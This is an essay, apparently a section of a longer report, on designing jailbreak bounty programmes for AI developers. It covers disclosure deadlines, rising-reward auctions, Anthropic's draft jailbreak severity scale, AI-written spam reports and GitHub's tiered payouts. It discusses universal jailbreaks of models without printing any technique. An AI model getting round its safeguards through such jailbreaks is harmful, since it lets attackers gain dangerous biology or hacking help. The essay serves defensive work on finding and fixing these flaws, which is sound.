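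The same argument should apply to jailbreaks that outsiders report to Anthropic. A 90-day deadline is almost 13 weeks, and 0DIN's tests implied that jailbreaks last 4 to 17 weeks on average. Many would stop working before the finder could publish, so publishing them would earn the finder little credit.

A fixed deadline for full publication would be dangerous if the developer couldn't yet block a universal biology jailbreak. Anthropic makes a similar exception for software that is hard to update, where it agrees a timetable with the maker. When it announced the shorter limits, some of its reports of serious flaws had already gone unpublished for more than 90 days, and it gave those software makers another 30. After 30 days, the finder of a severe jailbreak could publish that it exists, which model it affects and when it was reported, but withhold the technique until a fix is ready.

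Finders also need some assurance that a fix works. iGuRu.gr, for example, relayed a complaint about a Claude jailbreak that had supposedly been resolved. A bounty program could invite finders to test the fix, since few people are better placed to notice a bad one, and could pay them again if the technique still works.

### A reward that rises until somebody claims it

All these bounties require the developer to guess a price. In 2002 the computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed a way to find it. A company offers a small reward for a flaw and raises it steadily until somebody reports one. It pays that person, then starts again from a low figure. The price at which somebody claims the reward measures how hard the system is to break. If a reward of $80,000 goes unclaimed, either nobody who knows about the offer and is eligible for it thinks the work is worth $80,000, or anyone who has a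 technique expects to get more for it elsewhere.

Suppose the reward for a universal jailbreak starts at $5,000 and rises by $1,000 a week. Three people could each find one, at costs of $12,000, $20,000 and $45,000 in time and computing. After seven weeks, the reward covers the cheapest finder's costs. If that person worries that rivals have similar costs, they will claim the reward soon afterwards, and the payout will be close to the lowest cost of breaking the model.

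If the cheapest finder knows that the next person needs $20,000, they can safely wait until just before week 15 and collect almost $20,000. The price then reflects the second-cheapest finder's costs. Ozment argued in 2004 that Schechter's scheme is best understood as an auction. If the two cheapest finders collude and wait for the third, they can share nearly $45,000 after 40 weeks. The developer would hear about the jailbreak 33 weeks later than it could have, and its model would look nearly four times as hard to break as it is.

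People who already have a technique may wait too, as long as the $1,000 weekly rise is worth more to them than the risk of losing the reward. A holder with no other use for the technique waits until the reward reaches about $14,000 if the weekly risk is 7%, about $6,700 if it is 15%, and $50,000 if it is 2%. The reward finally claimed therefore depends partly on how much finders fear competition.

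A developer can avoid this by raising the reward by a small percentage each week. If that percentage is lower than the weekly risk of losing the technique, someone who holds it can expect to earn less by waiting, whatever the current reward. With a 5% weekly risk, for example, the reward could rise by 3% a week. But it would then take 23 weeks to double, and Anthropic has been releasing models about six weeks apart, enough time for the reward to grow by only 19%. The developer would have to carry the reward over from one model to the next, so the final price would reflect a series of models instead of one.

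No AI developer appears to have tried a continuously rising reward. OpenAI's increase from $25,000 to $50,000 could have served as a crude version if the public knew whether anyone had claimed the lower amount. OpenAI could publish that information without revealing anything about a jailbreak technique.

Occasional bounty increases also give finders a reason to delay reporting until the next one. OpenAI addressed this in its security bounty by paying the difference on awards from the 30 days before the November increase. If a developer promised in advance to do the same for jailbreaks, over a longer period, finders would lose nothing by reporting early.

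### Scoring severity

A bounty with graded payments needs a way to grade jailbreaks. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, for hacking jailbreaks, runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times as serious as the last. Anthropic is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, according to Quartz (2026). An assessor scores four axes and adds the scores to get a provisional level:

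- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have. A zero here ends the assessment at level 0.
- Breadth is how many distinct targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little work and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
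- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The assessor can raise the provisional level but not lower it. One reason to raise it is that the developer has no quick way to block the technique.

Capability gain can be tested by giving the same task to other models and tools. Discoverability is harder to score, because someone has to judge who else knows the technique or could work it out. A technique gets the full score if it is public or so easy to find that it might as well be. It scores zero if it takes months of specialist work, if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, or both.

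That wording combines whether the reporter will keep quiet with how easily others could find the technique. A trusted reporter might keep quiet about a technique that hundreds of people could find in an afternoon. The reporter's silence would support a score of zero, but the ease of finding the technique would support a much higher one. The urgency of the fix depends on how easily others could find the technique, not on the reporter's silence. Duplicate reports would help to measure that ease, but a single report is weak evidence that nobody else has the technique, especially if the programme pays only the first finder.

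Anthropic presents the scale as a way for companies and governments to discuss risk, and hasn't proposed using it to set rewards. Basing rewards on the total score would create bad incentives, because finders would earn less for a rare technique than for an equally powerful common one, and could increase the score by leaking a technique before reporting it. A bounty program could instead base payments on the first three axes and use discoverability to decide how fast to respond.

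### Floods of AI-written reports

Open bounties now attract large numbers of worthless reports, many of them written by AI. The bounty platform Bugcrowd reported that its queue had grown by 334% in three weeks (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026, *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*). The curl project ended its bounty in January 2026 after a similar surge in reports. Other programmes have made it harder to submit reports. Immunefi limits new researchers to one report a day until one of their reports earns a payment, and Cantina takes a deposit that it keeps if the report is spam.

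In *Raising the bar* (May 2026), the code-hosting company GitHub welcomed the use of AI but required a working demonstration of harm. It also replaced cash with branded merchandise for findings that pose no significant risk. Two months later, it split its bounty in two (GitHub, 2026). According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026), the public payment for a critical flaw had been $20,000 to more than $30,000.

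| Severity | Public programme | Invited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

A researcher qualifies for the higher tier with one critical-severity finding, two high, four medium or seven low. People without a track record can still send up to four reports to the public programme. This arrangement limits how many reports GitHub's staff must handle.

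GitHub's tiered bounty also gives some researchers a reason to delay. Suppose someone has already reported six low-severity findings and now has a critical flaw and another low-severity one. If they report the low-severity flaw first, they qualify for the higher tier and earn $250 + $30,000. If they report the critical flaw first, they earn only $10,000 + $1,000. If GitHub admits them to the higher tier promptly, holding back the critical flaw earns more on average unless it has more than about a 64% chance of losing its value in the meantime. OpenAI's security bounty now has five loyalty tiers with increasing bonuses, which could have a similar effect. A jailbreak programme with tiers should pay the higher rate on the finding that earns someone their promotion.

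Oyama and colleagues model whether such obstacles, which they call friction, help the company that runs the bounty. Expert researchers and attackers race to find the same severe flaws. Researchers join only if the expected reward covers the trouble of taking part, while attackers never use the platform and so face no extra cost. The company's cost is:

C = K × (m × P₁ × D + n × P₂ × p) + β × n × α

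Here K is the chance that a severe flaw remains in the software. Each of m attackers has a chance P₁ of finding it first and doing damage D, and each of n researchers has a chance P₂ of finding it first and earning a bounty p. The last term is the cost of handling reports, where α is each researcher's effort and β is the handling cost per unit of effort.

In the main example, more friction cuts the number of researchers from about 26 to 9. If handling reports costs nothing, the company's total cost rises by 9%, because attackers win more races. If the handling cost, β, is 0.4, the total falls by 6%, because the company has fewer reports to handle. The two effects balance when β is about 0.21. When an attack does more than three times as much damage, the balance point rises to 0.85, so friction is riskiest for the companies an attack would hurt most. In the main example, a company that readjusts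 its bounty after the change never gains from friction, since it could have reduced the number of researchers more cheaply by offering a smaller bounty.

The numbers are illustrative. Every report in the model comes from an expert's genuine search, so the model can't show the rules' main benefit, which is stopping junk reports. It also assumes that researchers and attackers look for the same flaws, which the RAND and browser studies give reason to doubt. Its most useful result is that success per researcher can mislead a platform. The researchers who remain face less competition and succeed more often, so that measure improves even as total finds fall.

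Jailbreak programmes probably need deposits and caps less than software programmes do. A developer can automatically run a submitted prompt against a fixed set of questions and discard it if nothing harmful comes back. This removes most false claims for a few cents each and puts almost no burden on honest finders. Oyama and colleagues also favour filters aimed at bad reports over general barriers, as long as the filters rarely reject good reports. Staff would still have to judge borderline cases, such as the 11 candidates from Trajectory Labs that Anthropic rejected.

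They also offer a test that a developer could apply to its own records. A rule has certainly helped if it saves more than the damage from one missed flaw multiplied by the fall in valid severe reports. Suppose a cap on submissions saves $100,000 a year, and valid reports of universal jailbreaks fall from three to two. The developer can be sure the cap helped only if a missed universal jailbreak would cost it less than $100,000.

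### Whether higher rewards create more private finds

Higher rewards might backfire by drawing in people who would otherwise never have looked for jailbreaks. Some will find techniques and not report them. For example, they may find something that doesn't qualify, or learn skills in a bounty that they later use elsewhere.

In the middle estimate for Fable 5, outsiders made 500 finds a year and withheld half of them. Suppose a higher reward increases search hours by 10%, adding 50 finds, and that the newcomers withhold only a fifth of theirs because they came for the money. If nobody else changed their behaviour, the number withheld would rise from 250 to 260. If the reward also persuaded one in ten of the existing withholders to report, the number would fall to 235. Persuading one in 25 of them would be enough to keep it at 250.

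Evidence from software suggests that larger bounties would attract few extra people. Oyama and colleagues cite a study of over 3,800 programme-months on HackerOne, which found that larger bounties brought in only slightly more reports. That weakens the objection, but also the case for relying on money to bring in more reports. The data end in 2020, and the best researchers may respond differently from the typical one. Stenberg has acknowledged that cutting a reward drives away some highly skilled people.

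Extra searchers also make it more likely that someone else will find a jailbreak its holder has kept private. Another study that Oyama and colleagues cite found that when the pandemic brought more researchers to a bounty platform, duplicate reports rose disproportionately. For common jailbreaks, more duplicates mean fewer new techniques per searcher and more pressure on people already holding one to report it before somebody else does. That pressure is much weaker for universal jailbreaks, which are probably rediscovered far less often.

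A bounty is most likely to increase the number of undisclosed jailbreaks when the developer advertises a large prize for universal jailbreaks and pays nothing for anything less. The newcomers it attracts would mostly find narrow techniques and have no reason to report them. If they withheld all 50 of their extra finds in the example, the bounty would have to persuade one in five of the existing withholders to report before the undisclosed total fell. Small, guaranteed payments for narrow techniques would get many of them reported and would cost little compared with the main prize.
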